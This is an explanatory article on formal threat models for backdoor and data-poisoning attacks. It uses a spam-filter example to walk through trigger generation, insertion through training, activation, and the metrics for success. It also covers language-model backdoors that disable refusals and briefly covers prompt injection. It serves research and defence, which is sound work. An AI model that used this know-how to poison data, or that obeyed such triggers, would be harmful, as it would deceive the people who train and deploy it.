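# The Formal Threat Model for Backdoor Attacks: Generation, Insertion and Activation

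## Background: trained models, poisoned data and backdoors

A backdoor attack targets a machine-learning model through its training. The model handles ordinary inputs normally, but when an input carries a particular feature, called the trigger, it gives an output that the attacker chose in advance. In the literature, the attacker is called the adversary, and the victim is whoever trains or adopts the model without knowing about the backdoor. "Trojan" is a common synonym for "backdoor". *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) dates the earliest demonstrations on deep neural networks to 2017.

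In the best-studied form of the attack, the adversary plants altered examples in the training data but does not modify the model directly. The victim trains on this data and unknowingly creates the backdoor. Many papers divide the attack into three stages: the adversary generates the poisoned examples, training inserts the backdoor, and a triggered input later activates it. Defining these stages precisely requires a little standard machine learning notation.

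### Models, loss and training

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. It is usually written f(x; Θ), where x is the input and Θ (capital theta) stands for all the parameters. For a spam filter, x is an email in numerical form and the output is a label, "spam" or "legitimate". Many classifiers choose the label in two steps, which Guo and colleagues write out. The function gives a probability for each possible label, and the classifier picks the label with the highest probability.

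The semicolon in f(x; Θ) separates the input x, which changes with every email, from the parameters Θ, which stay fixed once training ends. Every email therefore passes through the same function. A backdoor attack takes effect only when Θ contains the backdoor and x contains the trigger.

Large networks have millions or billions of parameters, too many to set by hand, so developers set them by training. Training uses a labelled dataset D = {(x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N)} of N inputs, each with a label y that is supposed to be the right answer. A loss function L measures how much the model's output disagrees with the label. A common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label in the dataset. It is zero when that probability is one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

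Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over the dataset as small as possible:

$$\Theta^{*} = \underset{\Theta}{\arg\min}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f(x_i;\Theta),\, y_i\big)$$

Here "arg min" means the value of Θ that makes the expression smallest. Some papers leave out the 1/N and minimise the sum, which gives the same answer for a fixed dataset. In practice, software starts from some initial parameters, measures the loss on a small batch of examples, computes how a slight change in each parameter would affect that loss, and moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times. For a large network, researchers expect this process to reach a low loss but not the exact minimum.

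Statisticians call this procedure empirical risk minimisation. A model's risk is its expected loss on the inputs it will receive in use. Nobody can compute this for a spam filter, because most of the relevant emails don't exist yet, so training instead minimises the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the training examples. The empirical risk is a good approximation to the extent that those examples resemble future emails and have correct labels.

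Poisoning exploits the fact that the formula has no term for where an example came from. The label yᵢ is whatever the dataset contains, whether or not it is true, and a pair that a stranger supplied counts as much in the average as one that the developer's own staff checked. Developers test the finished model, usually by measuring its accuracy (the share of correct answers) on examples held back from training. If those examples are all clean, the test measures only performance on clean inputs.

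A language model fits the same notation. It works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the first phase of training, x is a stretch of text, y is the next token, and f assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The text already contains the labels, so nobody has to write them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify this as self-supervised learning in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In later fine-tuning, x is typically a prompt and y a model answer, and the loss is a sum over the answer's tokens. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the f(x; Θ) notation in *BadJudge* for language models that grade other models' answers, where the input includes an instruction and a response and the output includes a score.

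With language models, the output can be any text, so the "label" an adversary wants may be a sentence or a whole manner of responding. The training data are also too plentiful for anyone to read. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget. Developers therefore collect text from a wide range of sources, many of which outsiders can write to.

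### The running example: a spam filter

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on 10,000 clean emails, each correctly labeled "spam" or "legitimate". An adversary who wants to get spam past the filter once it is in service adds 100 poisoned emails to the training data. Each poisoned email contains the trigger, t, which can be any feature that the adversary can put into an email and that ordinary emails lack. Each is also labeled "legitimate". This is the target label, k, the output the adversary wants from the filter whenever t is present.

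The company doesn't know about the poisoned emails, so it trains on the whole collection with its usual loss function and software. If the attack works, the filter sorts everyday mail about as well as one trained on clean data, but lets through spam that contains t. The company is the victim in the technical sense, although the people who open the spam may be harmed more.

The numbers in this example are invented, but the proportions are plausible. Tong and colleagues poisoned between 1% and 20% of their judge model's training data, and the share in the example is near the bottom of that range. Vassilev and colleagues trace poisoning attacks on spam filters to 2008, well before the first backdoors in deep networks.

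### What a threat model is for

Whether the company's filter is secure depends on what the adversary can do. No filter is secure against someone who can rewrite its parameters, but almost any filter is secure against someone who can only send ordinary mail. A security claim therefore needs a threat model, which specifies the adversary the claim applies to. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

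The adversary's goal is often narrower than making the model fail in any way. Carlini and colleagues point out that in malware detection, a defender may care only about malicious programs classified as benign, and not about benign programs classified as malicious. Similarly, in the spam example, the adversary wants spam labelled as legitimate and gains nothing when the filter blocks a legitimate message.

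A white-box adversary knows the training data, the model's architecture and the settings of the training procedure. A black-box adversary knows little or nothing about the system and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. A gray-box adversary's knowledge falls anywhere between the two. Vassilev and colleagues also list six capabilities an adversary may have against models like the spam filter, including control over some of the training data, over the model's parameters, and over test inputs, which the model receives in use. They observe that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training data and test inputs. The spam adversary uses both when it inserts 100 emails before training and sends an email containing the trigger afterwards.

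Carlini and colleagues argue that a threat model makes claims about a defence falsifiable. Without one, a proposed defence is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. With one, a test can refute a claim such as "this training method resists any adversary who controls no more than 100 of the emails". An attack must also fit the threat model to refute the claim. If a defence is claimed to withstand changes to an image up to a certain size by one measure, an attack that uses a different measure may be useful research, but it doesn't refute that claim. They also hold that defenders should assume the adversary knows how the defence works, an old principle in cryptography. They were writing about adversarial examples, a different kind of attack, but their argument doesn't depend on the type of attack.

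Papers on backdoors report an attack success rate, roughly the share of triggered inputs that produce the target output. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that such rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model. A backdoor that steers a system to one chosen output and a visible patch that only degrades its performance can both have a "success rate" of 90%, but the two figures measure different risks.

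### Three attacks that are not backdoors

People often confuse backdoors with other ways of making a model misbehave. The spam filter is enough to tell them apart.

**Poisoning that lowers accuracy everywhere.** Poisoning means any interference with a model during training, and backdoors are one kind. An older kind aims to make the model useless. In the 2008 attack, as Vassilev and colleagues describe it, the poisoned emails were labeled "spam" but contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to reject mail people wanted. The taxonomy's term for this is availability poisoning. It ruins the filter's performance on clean inputs, so a company that tests its filter on a few hundred trustworthy emails will probably catch it, whereas a successful backdoor leaves that performance nearly intact. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, therefore judge that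 testing on a local set of clean examples easily exposes the older kind of poisoning but does little against backdoors.

Backdoor attacks and what the taxonomy calls targeted poisoning both preserve a model's general accuracy, so good performance on clean test data isn't enough to identify a backdoor. In targeted poisoning, the adversary makes the model get a few specific inputs wrong, such as one particular email, without modifying those inputs. Li and colleagues distinguish the two attacks by the trigger, which only a backdoor uses. A targeted attack works only on the inputs the adversary chose beforehand, whereas an adversary with a backdoor can add the trigger to new inputs, such as spam written after the filter was trained.

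**Adversarial examples.** The adversary takes a finished, honestly trained filter and searches for a change to a spam email, often a small one, that makes the filter classify it as legitimate. Researchers showed this against simple spam filters in 2004. An adversarial example exploits a weakness that honest training left behind, whereas a backdoor adversary creates the weakness. The backdoor adversary therefore chooses the trigger before the model exists, while finding an adversarial example usually requires many queries to the finished model or a substitute for it.

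Researchers have built "universal" perturbations, single fixed patterns that cause errors when added to most images. Someone who saw only the finished model at work could easily mistake such a pattern for a backdoor trigger. Suppose we removed the poisoned examples, retrained the model from scratch, and tried the pattern again. A trigger should stop working, since the new model would not have learned the association it relies on. A universal perturbation may well still work, because Vassilev and colleagues report that such patterns carry over even between networks of different design.

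Sources seem to disagree about how much a backdoor adversary must control once the model is in use, probably because they mean different kinds of control. Li and colleagues put the inference stage (the model's everyday operation) outside the adversary's control, while the NIST taxonomy requires control of test inputs. Somebody must be able to put t into an email that reaches the filter. But the adversary need not query the filter repeatedly, see its probabilities or alter the software around it, which is the sort of access Li and colleagues mean when they compare backdoors with adversarial examples. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a hybrid attack that needs both a poisoned model and a perturbation crafted at the time of use. The paper still treats backdoors and adversarial examples as related but distinct, and the distinction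 holds for the hybrid because each half would be recognisable on its own.

**Prompt injection** targets language models. Suppose that the company replaces its filter with a language model instructed to sort spam from legitimate mail, and a spammer adds an instruction to an email to mark it as legitimate. The model may comply. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the flaw to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel, and compare it with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form. The spammer's instruction works through its meaning, on a model that can follow instructions and that nobody has tampered with. A backdoor trigger needs no meaning, because its effect comes from the poisoned examples in the training data. To a model that never trained on those examples, the trigger is just another feature of the text.

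The same taxonomy describes adversaries who poison the data for a language model's later training so that typing a certain word into a prompt switches off the model's refusals. This is a backdoor because the word would do nothing to a model trained on clean data, even though it looks like a prompting attack to anyone watching the conversation.

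## The three-stage definition and its origins

Tong and colleagues describe all three stages of the attack in Appendix A of *BadJudge*, as an introduction for readers new to backdoors. They start with a model f(·; Θ), where the dot stands for the model's input, and a clean dataset D of inputs and labels. The adversary aims to backdoor the model through generation, insertion and activation.

In the generation stage, the adversary chooses a trigger t from a set T of possible triggers and a target label k from a set K of possible targets. (There may be more than one of each.) The adversary then picks a subset D′ of the clean dataset, much smaller than D itself. A trigger function A(x, t) takes a clean input x and returns the same input with the trigger added. The adversary applies it to every input in D′ and changes every label to k, which produces the poisoned set:

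$$\tilde{D}' = \{(\tilde{x}_i,\, k) \;:\; \tilde{x}_i = A(x_i, t),\; (x_i, y_i) \in D'\}$$

The tilde marks anything poisoned, and the prime marks a subset.

In the insertion stage, the adversary mixes the poisoned set with the rest of the clean data, written D \ D′ ("D without D′"). An "unknowing victim" downloads the mixture and trains on it, and ends up with compromised parameters:

$$\tilde{\Theta} = \underset{\Theta}{\arg\min}\;\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)\in D\setminus D'} L\big(f(x;\Theta),\,y\big) \;+\; \frac{1}{|\tilde{D}'|}\sum_{(\tilde{x},k)\in \tilde{D}'} L\big(f(\tilde{x};\Theta),\,k\big)$$

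Here N is the number of clean examples, and |D̃′| is the number of poisoned ones. The first term is the average loss on the clean examples, and the second is the average loss on the poisoned ones. A single set of parameters has to keep both low.

In the activation stage, the victim puts the model into service, and an input that carries the trigger now produces k. Tong and colleagues attach two measurements to this stage. One uses a set of triggered test inputs, D̃_τ, and the other a set of clean test inputs, D_τ. The function I(a, b) equals 1 when a and b are the same and 0 otherwise:

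$$\varepsilon_1 = \frac{1}{|\tilde{D}_\tau|}\sum_{(\tilde{x},k)\in\tilde{D}_\tau} I\big(f(\tilde{x};\tilde{\Theta}),\,k\big) \qquad\qquad \varepsilon_2 = \frac{1}{|D_\tau|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_\tau} I\big(f(x;\tilde{\Theta}),\,f(x;\Theta)\big)$$

The attack success rate, ε₁, is the share of triggered inputs that get the target label. Clean accuracy, ε₂, is the share of clean inputs on which the poisoned model (parameters Θ̃) agrees with a clean model (parameters Θ).

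For the spam filter, generation is when the adversary turns 100 spam emails into poisoned ones. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) uses nearly the same example, with a small watermark as the trigger. Insertion happens when the company trains its filter on a collection that includes those 100 emails, while the adversary simply waits. Activation happens later, perhaps by months, when someone sends the company's users new spam containing t and the filter lets it through. If the filter passes 450 of 500 test spam emails that contain t, the attack success rate is 90%. If it also classifies 990 of 1,000 everyday emails the same way as a cleanly trained filter, its clean accuracy is 99%.

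### Slips in the published text

The printed appendix differs from these formulas in several places. The intended meaning is clear, but some of the slips would change the definition if taken literally.

In the name of the second stage, "Trigger Insertion", "insertion" means what training does to the model's parameters. The sentence under that heading describes an adversary trying to put the backdoor into the model, and the appendix's list of stages puts "backdoor" before all three names. Adding a trigger to an input is part of the first stage, where the function A does it.

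Tong and colleagues write the clean remainder as D \ D̃, although the body of their paper has the correct D \ D′. They never define D̃. If it stands for the poisoned set, the subtraction removes nothing, because the poisoned emails contain t and the emails in a clean dataset do not.

The appendix introduces both the clean and the poisoned test set as D̃_τ. However, the formula for clean accuracy divides by the size of D_τ, without the tilde, so D_τ must denote the clean set.

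The formula for attack success also has a clean x where it needs the triggered x̃. As written, it measures how often the poisoned model gives the target label to clean inputs, which for the spam filter is the share of ordinary mail classified as legitimate. The remaining errors are harmless. One sum runs over the size of the poisoned set instead of the set itself, the poisoned model is written as f̃ in one place and f′ in another, and N is never defined.

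### BadNets: a dishonest trainer

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the first well-known formal account of a backdoor in a deep network, but it did not divide the attack into stages. The paper addresses the risk of outsourcing training. Training a large network could take weeks on many processors, so users often sent the job to a cloud provider. In the threat model, the user sends the training data and a description of the network to a trainer, who is the adversary and sends back parameters. Because the user doesn't fully trust the trainer, the user measures the model's accuracy on held-back validation data and rejects the model if its accuracy is below a target a\*.

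The adversary therefore has two goals. The first is to pass the user's test:

$$\mathcal{A}\big(F_{\Theta^{adv}},\, D_{valid}\big) \;\geq\; a^{*}$$

In this formula 𝒜 is accuracy, F is the network, and Θ^adv stands for the parameters that the adversary returns. The second goal needs a way of picking out the triggered inputs. Gu and colleagues use a predicate, a function P(x) that equals 1 if x carries the trigger and 0 if it does not. On every input with P(x) = 1, the backdoored model should give a label l(x) that differs from the label an honestly trained model would give:

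$$\text{for all } x \text{ with } P(x)=1:\quad \arg\max F_{\Theta^{adv}}(x) \;=\; l(x) \;\neq\; \arg\max F_{\Theta^{*}}(x)$$

"Arg max" picks the class with the highest probability, and Θ\* stands for the honest parameters. Since l can be any function, the formula covers an adversary who wants one particular output as well as one who only wants the model to make errors.

The condition is slightly too strict for backdoors with a fixed target label. If a legitimate email happens to contain t, the honest filter and the backdoored filter should both classify it as legitimate, which is fine with the spammer, but the formula requires them to disagree. The condition works for these backdoors only if it is limited to inputs that an honest model would give a different label.

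Poisoned data is not part of either goal. The trainer in *BadNets* may add examples to the training set, change the learning rate, or write the parameters by hand. But Gu and colleagues mainly used poisoned training data in their experiments, and later papers adopted that technique more than the outsourcing scenario.

### Chen and colleagues: a key and a probability

In the same year, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) described a much weaker adversary, such as an insider at a company that uses face recognition on its doors. The insider can slip a few examples into the training set but knows nothing about the model or the rest of the data.

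They define the adversary by three things: a target label yᵗ, a key k, and a function Σ that turns the key into a set of inputs, called backdoor instances. If the key is a pair of reading glasses, Σ(k) contains pictures of people wearing them. If the key is one photograph of the attacker's face, Σ(k) contains that photograph with small variations of the sort a different camera might introduce. Two attacks that look quite different thus fit one definition. The attack succeeds if

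$$\Pr\big(f_\theta(x^{b}) = y^{t}\big) \text{ is high, for } x^{b} \in \Sigma(k)$$

and Chen and colleagues suggest above 90% as "high". The model must also do well on clean test data. Compared with *BadNets*, this replaces a demand on every triggered input with a rate, which a researcher can estimate from a sample. A probability over Σ(k) depends on how one samples from it, though, and the general definition leaves that open. In the photograph case they draw the variations at random from a fixed range.

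Their attack already contains much of the later three-stage sequence. The adversary first generates "poisoning samples" for the training set, the victim trains the model, and the adversary then creates the backdoor instances at test time. In their experiments with a pattern as the key, around 50 poisoning samples in a dataset of about 600,000 images were enough for a success rate above 90%.

### How the pipeline took shape

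Over the next few years, researchers settled on an adversary who can change only the training data. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) assumes an adversary who can alter some of the training samples and their labels but "cannot manipulate the training process or final model". It also requires the poisoned model to give exactly the same output as the clean model on every input without the trigger. Clean accuracy in *BadJudge* is a measurable version of this requirement, giving the rate of agreement that the 2018 paper required to be perfect.

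In their 2020 survey, Li, Jiang and colleagues describe *BadNets*, the older attack, as making some poisoned images and releasing the training set to victims, who train their own models. This is a fair account of the technique, and the survey notes that the attack also works when the adversary controls training. But in the original attack the adversary trains the model and the user checks it on its return, whereas the survey's description has the victim train the model and leaves out the user's check.

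The objective has a separate history. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, split the training loss into a "clean task" and a "backdoor task" while working on a defence. Xia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, wrote the objective as the sum of an average over the clean set and an average over the poisoned set, the form that appears in *BadJudge*.

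*Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which shares three authors with that paper, combines the stages into a "general pipeline": poisoning set generation, backdoor injection and backdoor activation. Attackers first select a small part of the clean training set, add a trigger with a "poison generator", and attach the target label. They then mix these poisoned samples into the training data and release the mixture, which victims download and train on. The paper cites *BadNets* for this step, so the retold version had become the standard one. Finally, the victims deploy their models and the attackers supply inputs that contain the trigger. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides a complete attack into the same three stages, so more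 than one group was using the division by then.

*BadJudge* closely matches the pipeline of Li, Sun and colleagues. Both papers write the model as f(·; Θ), the trigger as t and the target label as k, and minimise the same sum of two averages. Tong and colleagues do not cite the earlier paper, *BadNets* or Chen and colleagues, so the resemblance is the basis for inferring that their definition came from the earlier paper. *BadJudge* also leaves N undefined, while Li, Sun and colleagues define it as the size of the clean training set. This is slight evidence that the formula in *BadJudge* came from another source, but both papers could have drawn on a third.

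The one substantive difference is that Li, Sun and colleagues add the poisoned examples to the *whole* clean set, whereas *BadJudge* replaces the original examples with their poisoned versions. Suppose the 100 spam emails come from the company's own 10,000 emails. If the poisoned versions replace the originals, the company trains on 9,900 clean emails and 100 poisoned ones. If they are added, it trains on all 10,000 clean emails plus the 100 poisoned ones, so each of the 100 spam emails appears twice, once as ordinary spam and once with t and the label "legitimate".

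*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) and Wang and colleagues replace training examples with poisoned ones, while Chen and colleagues add poisoned examples to the training set. Chen and colleagues' adversary can only add, because someone who can't see the training set can't remove anything from it. At low poisoning rates, the choice barely changes the poisoned fraction (1% against 0.99% in the example), but it matters for the threat model because replacement assumes an adversary who can edit or delete the victim's data.

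The definition has carried over to language models with little change. In *BadLLM-TG* (2026), a user "may unknowingly download" the poisoned dataset and train on it. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) trains on the union of a clean and a poisoned set, and replaces the single label k with a response that can differ between poisoned examples.

### Four notations compared

| | Gu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Li, Sun and colleagues | Tong and colleagues |
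|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | no symbol of its own | key k | t | t, from a set T |
| Triggered input | any x with P(x) = 1 | any xᵇ in Σ(k) | x′ = T(x, t) | x̃ = A(x, t) |
| Output the adversary wants | l(x) | yᵗ | k | k, from a set K |
| Who trains the model | adversary | victim | victim | victim |
| Success on triggered inputs | output differs from the honest model's on every one | high probability of yᵗ | in words only | ε₁, the share that get k |
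| Normal behaviour | validation accuracy of at least a\* | high accuracy on clean test data | in words only | ε₂, agreement with a clean model |

These papers use the same letters for different things. Chen and colleagues use k for a key, which is a trigger, but the two later papers use k for a label. Li, Sun and colleagues use T for a function, while Tong and colleagues use it for a set of triggers. Xia and colleagues reverse the usual notation, writing k for the trigger and t for the target.

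### What the stages add, and what they leave out

*BadNets* treats a backdoor as a property of a model's final parameters, so the two goals apply equally whether the trainer wrote the backdoor in by hand or the model learned it from data. The three-stage definition is narrower because it describes one way of producing such a model, but it specifies an order of events. The adversary must choose the trigger and finish the poisoned set before training starts, and can't revise either in response to how training goes. The order also helps to classify defences, which Wang and colleagues sort by whether they clean the data before training, interfere with the backdoor during training, or act after training.

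The staged definition also states who performs each step more explicitly than Chen and colleagues did. The adversary prepares the data, but the victim's own training run puts the backdoor into the model. The definition therefore has to call the victim "unknowing", a word that would be redundant in *BadNets*, where the user only receives a bad model. The roles are less clear at the last stage. In Li, Sun and colleagues' account, the attackers supply the triggered inputs, while the appendix to *BadJudge* moves from the victim deploying the model to the measurements without describing anyone sending a trigger.

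The three-stage definition leaves out two older ideas, one of which is the secret key. Chen and colleagues borrowed it from conventional software, where a backdoor may require a password that only the attacker knows. If k is secret, nobody else can produce the inputs in Σ(k). They test this by measuring how often inputs made with a wrong key, such as a different pair of glasses, still get the target label. The rate should be zero.

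Neither ε₁ nor ε₂ measures whether features other than t also activate the backdoor. For example, a spam filter that has learned to pass any email with an odd feature would score perfectly on emails containing t, and nearly perfectly on everyday mail if odd features are rare there. The attack would succeed by both measures, even though any spammer who happened to include an odd feature could get through the filter.

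The three-stage definition also drops the acceptance test. In *BadNets*, a model that falls short of a\* never goes into use, so normal behaviour is a condition of the attack. In the three-stage definition, the victim trains and then deploys the model without a check in between, and ε₂ has no minimum. An attack that wrecked the filter's everyday performance would still complete all three stages. Some papers on poisoned data did keep a threshold. Chen and colleagues looked for accuracy above 95% on clean test data, and Xia and colleagues constrained their optimisation problem with a minimum clean accuracy.

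The three stages also do not cover everything in *BadJudge* itself. In the strongest of the paper's three settings, the victim downloads poisoned weights instead of poisoned data. The adversary has already trained the model, and so is much closer to the dishonest trainer of 2017 than to the adversary in the appendix.

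## What the adversary and the victim are assumed to know and control

An adversary can create a backdoor by controlling some of the training data, the training process, or the finished weights (the network's parameters). Only the adversary who controls data fits the three-stage definition exactly. Published attacks and defences cover all three kinds of control, so a result from one paper may not apply to the adversary in another.

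### Control over data, training or weights

The definition fully fits the case where the adversary can only add emails to the spam filter's training data. The adversary makes the 100 poisoned emails, and the company trains and deploys the filter.

Now suppose the company lacks the computing power to train the filter, so it sends its 10,000 emails to a contractor, who is the adversary. The contractor can add poisoned emails and also change the loss function or the training settings. The company does nothing more until it gets the filter back. Alternatively, someone might get hold of an honestly trained filter before the company installs it and change the weights directly. The backdoor then doesn't come from training, so nobody makes a poisoned set.

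| The adversary controls | Generation | Insertion | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some training data | Adversary makes the poisoned set | Victim trains on it | Victim deploys the model and a triggered input arrives |
| The training process | Adversary, if it uses poisoned data | Adversary trains the model | Same |
| The finished weights | Does not happen | Adversary edits the weights | Same |

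Guo and colleagues call the parties Eve, Alice and Bob. Under "partial control", Eve poisons the data, Alice trains the model and Bob uses it. Under "full control", Eve trains the model and there is no Alice. An adversary with partial control may not control the labels. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where an attacker can submit files to a shared threat-intelligence platform but antivirus software supplies the labels. The standard definition assumes that the adversary controls both the inputs and the labels, since every poisoned example carries the label k.

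If the dishonest contractor trains on poisoned emails with the ordinary loss, the formula for Θ̃ still describes the resulting parameters. But the victim does no training, and the adversary no longer has to follow the order of events. A contractor who dislikes the result of one training run can choose another trigger and train again, which someone who planted emails in a public dataset can't do.

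A threat model can also give the adversary powers that the attack never uses. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, a study of image classifiers by Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), describes one victim who downloads a poisoned dataset and another who outsources training to the adversary. In both cases the adversary only poisons data and does not change the loss function, the optimisation or the architecture. One set of experiments can therefore represent both scenarios, but it gives no evidence about a contractor who does change the loss function, although the threat model would allow this.

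Some attacks don't fit any single row of the table. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) use the term "code poisoning" in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* for attacks in which the adversary tampers with the training software. The victim inserts the backdoor by training the model, as in the standard definition, but the training data is clean. In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data and send the changes to a server, which combines them. A dishonest participant controls its own share of the training, so the adversary and the honest participants insert the backdoor together. Vassilev and colleagues report that most such backdoors fade unless the dishonest participants keep taking part.

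### A backdoor with no poisoned set

In 2017, Gu and colleagues allowed their dishonest trainer to set parameters by hand, but they mainly poisoned data, as did most later work. Hong and colleagues edited the weights of trained image classifiers by hand until a small pattern in the image produced the target label. Because this attack involves no training, the adversary doesn't always need the training data, and a few similar samples from public sources are enough.

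The tests covered four image datasets (handwritten digits, house numbers, small photographs and faces) and four network designs. The edited models gave the target label on at least 96% of triggered inputs and lost less than about three percentage points of accuracy on clean ones. The comparison models were backdoored the usual way, by poisoning 5% to 20% of the training examples.

Hong and colleagues conclude that the aim of putting a backdoor in a model is separate from the method of poisoning. The three-stage definition combines the two, and their attack shows which parts of it belong to the aim and which to the method. The trigger t, the target label k and the function A(x, t) still apply, because someone still has to add the trigger to a test input. ε₁ and ε₂ also still apply, because they depend only on how the finished model behaves. The poisoned set is empty, the poisoning rate is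 zero, and the second term of the training objective has no examples to average over.

Guo and colleagues leave attacks that edit a model's parameters directly out of their survey because they consider them inflexible and of limited interest. Hong and colleagues argue instead that direct editing gives the adversary more freedom than poisoning does. Their success rates suggest the method is practical, at least for image classifiers of the size they tested. However, the attack requires a much stronger adversary. Chen and colleagues had already mentioned an insider who changes a model's parameters directly, but set that case aside because it requires access to the victim's system that an outsider rarely has.

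Hong and colleagues suggest that an outside trainer supply a cryptographic proof that it performed the agreed computation. Such a proof would rule out edited weights and altered loss functions, but not poisoned data, since the computation can run exactly as agreed on a dataset that contains 100 bad emails. In effect, the proof would reduce an adversary who controls training or weights to one who controls only data, the adversary that the three-stage definition describes.

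### The official definition

The glossary of the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, the closest thing to an official source, defines a backdoor poisoning attack as a poisoning attack that "causes a model to perform an adversary-selected behaviour" when the input follows a particular backdoor pattern. Other work in this literature calls this pattern a trigger.

The glossary's definition doesn't mention stages, a victim or a poisoned dataset. The glossary uses "poisoning" for both data poisoning, where the adversary controls part of the training data, and model poisoning, where the adversary interferes with the model itself. A filter with hand-edited weights therefore counts as the result of a backdoor poisoning attack, even though it doesn't meet the three-stage definition.

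The taxonomy is less consistent about the boundaries between kinds of control. One glossary entry describes model poisoning as changing the training process, and another ties it to control over the model's parameters, so the term covers both the dishonest contractor and the person who edits a finished filter. Control over source code is a separate capability. The statement that backdoor attacks need control of both training data and test inputs holds only for attacks through data, since the same document lists backdoors among the possible results of model poisoning and of control over source code. The glossary also defines "trojan" as a malicious change to a model, but also lists it as another name for the pattern that activates the change.

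NIST has said it plans to update the taxonomy annually. Its publication page for the March 2025 edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, lists corrections but no later edition.

### How much of the data the adversary sees

In the three-stage definition, the adversary picks the subset D′ from the victim's clean dataset D. Read literally, this means the adversary has seen at least those examples and knows the victim will use them. Many attacks assume more. According to Li, Sun and colleagues, the usual pipeline assumes that all the training data comes from one source and that the adversary can see all of it.

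Adversaries with the same kind of control can differ in what they know. Chen and colleagues' adversary controls some of the data but knows nothing about the model or the rest of the data. Guo and colleagues' Eve also controls some of the data, but may know the architecture, the loss function and the training settings.

Li, Sun and colleagues study a case they call "data-constrained". The victim combines a small private dataset with data from several public sources, and the adversary can see and poison only part of the public data. The paper considers constraints on number, class and domain, which for the spam filter might mean that the adversary has only a few emails, only spam and no legitimate mail, or only emails from another country. In experiments on image classifiers, the success rate of existing attacks fell markedly as each constraint tightened.

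Chen and colleagues reported success rates above 90% for an adversary who sees no training data. The two results seem to conflict, but most of the difference comes from how the experiments were set up. To simulate this adversary, Chen and colleagues split one collection of face images into three separate parts, one for training, one for making poisoned examples and one for testing. The adversary had never seen the victim's photographs, but its own came from the same collection. In the data-constrained case, the adversary's examples follow a different distribution from the victim's. An adversary may therefore succeed without the victim's data if it has similar data, and do much worse if it has neither.

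Li, Sun and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues among those who followed the usual pipeline. This is wrong about the threat model, because Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that the adversary has no access to the training set. It is a reasonable criticism of their experiment, though, where all the images came from one source.

The definition needs a small change to cover either adversary. The clean examples that become poisoned must come from some dataset the adversary has, which need not be part of D. The adversary also no longer controls the poisoning rate. Suppose it publishes 10,000 emails, 100 of them poisoned, and expects a rate of 1%. If the company adds 90,000 emails of its own, the rate is 0.1%, and the adversary has no way of knowing.

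This is normal for language models trained on web text. Vassilev and colleagues note that some publishers distribute a training set as a list of web addresses, and that an outsider who acquires one of the sites can change its content. That outsider controls the text at one address but may know nothing about how the developer will filter the rest or what else they will add.

### What "unknowing" means

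The definition calls the victim "unknowing", meaning that while training and deploying the model, the victim does not know that a backdoor exists, what its trigger and target are, or which training examples are poisoned.

The company has all 100 poisoned emails on its own disks, and an employee may have opened one and taken it for a labelling mistake. But the company does not know that this email is one of a set that somebody planted. It may know everything else about the filter, including every parameter and training setting.

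An unknowing victim can still be distrustful. The user in *BadNets* does not fully trust the trainer, so they test the model. A company can believe that poisoning is common, inspect its data and still be unknowing if the inspection finds nothing.

If the company doesn't know that a backdoor exists, it can't know that t is its trigger, so the first kind of ignorance implies the others. But a tip-off could tell the company that its filter has a backdoor without revealing the trigger, and the company could then withdraw the filter. Work on defences often starts from roughly this position. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) assumes a defender who suspects that a language model has a backdoor and can read and change its weights, but doesn't need the training data, the settings, the method of insertion or the exact trigger. Abad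 and colleagues' defender doesn't know which trigger the adversary used, "if any", and so is unknowing in the full sense.

In an experiment, the same researchers usually act as both adversary and victim. Li, Han and colleagues put backdoors into language models and then tested their defence on those models, so they knew every trigger. In such a paper, the assumption that the victim doesn't know the trigger is a rule about what information the defence may use. Tuning the defence's settings using the real trigger would break that rule, even if the researchers wrote in their threat model that the defender had never seen it.

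### The acceptance test in *BadNets*

In the threat model of Gu and colleagues, the user accepts the returned model only if its accuracy on held-out validation data reaches a target, a\*. This target may come from the user's knowledge of the task, a contract with the trainer, or the accuracy of a simpler model the user trained in-house.

The test is useful against a lazy or incompetent trainer. To see why it reveals nothing about triggered inputs, let q be the share of validation examples that happen to contain the trigger. The measured accuracy is then

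$$\mathcal{A} \;=\; (1-q)\,a_{clean} \;+\; q\,a_{trig}$$

where a_clean is the model's accuracy on the examples without the trigger and a_trig is its accuracy on those with it. If no validation example contains the trigger, q is zero and the second term disappears. The model could get every triggered input right or every one wrong, and the user would measure exactly the same accuracy.

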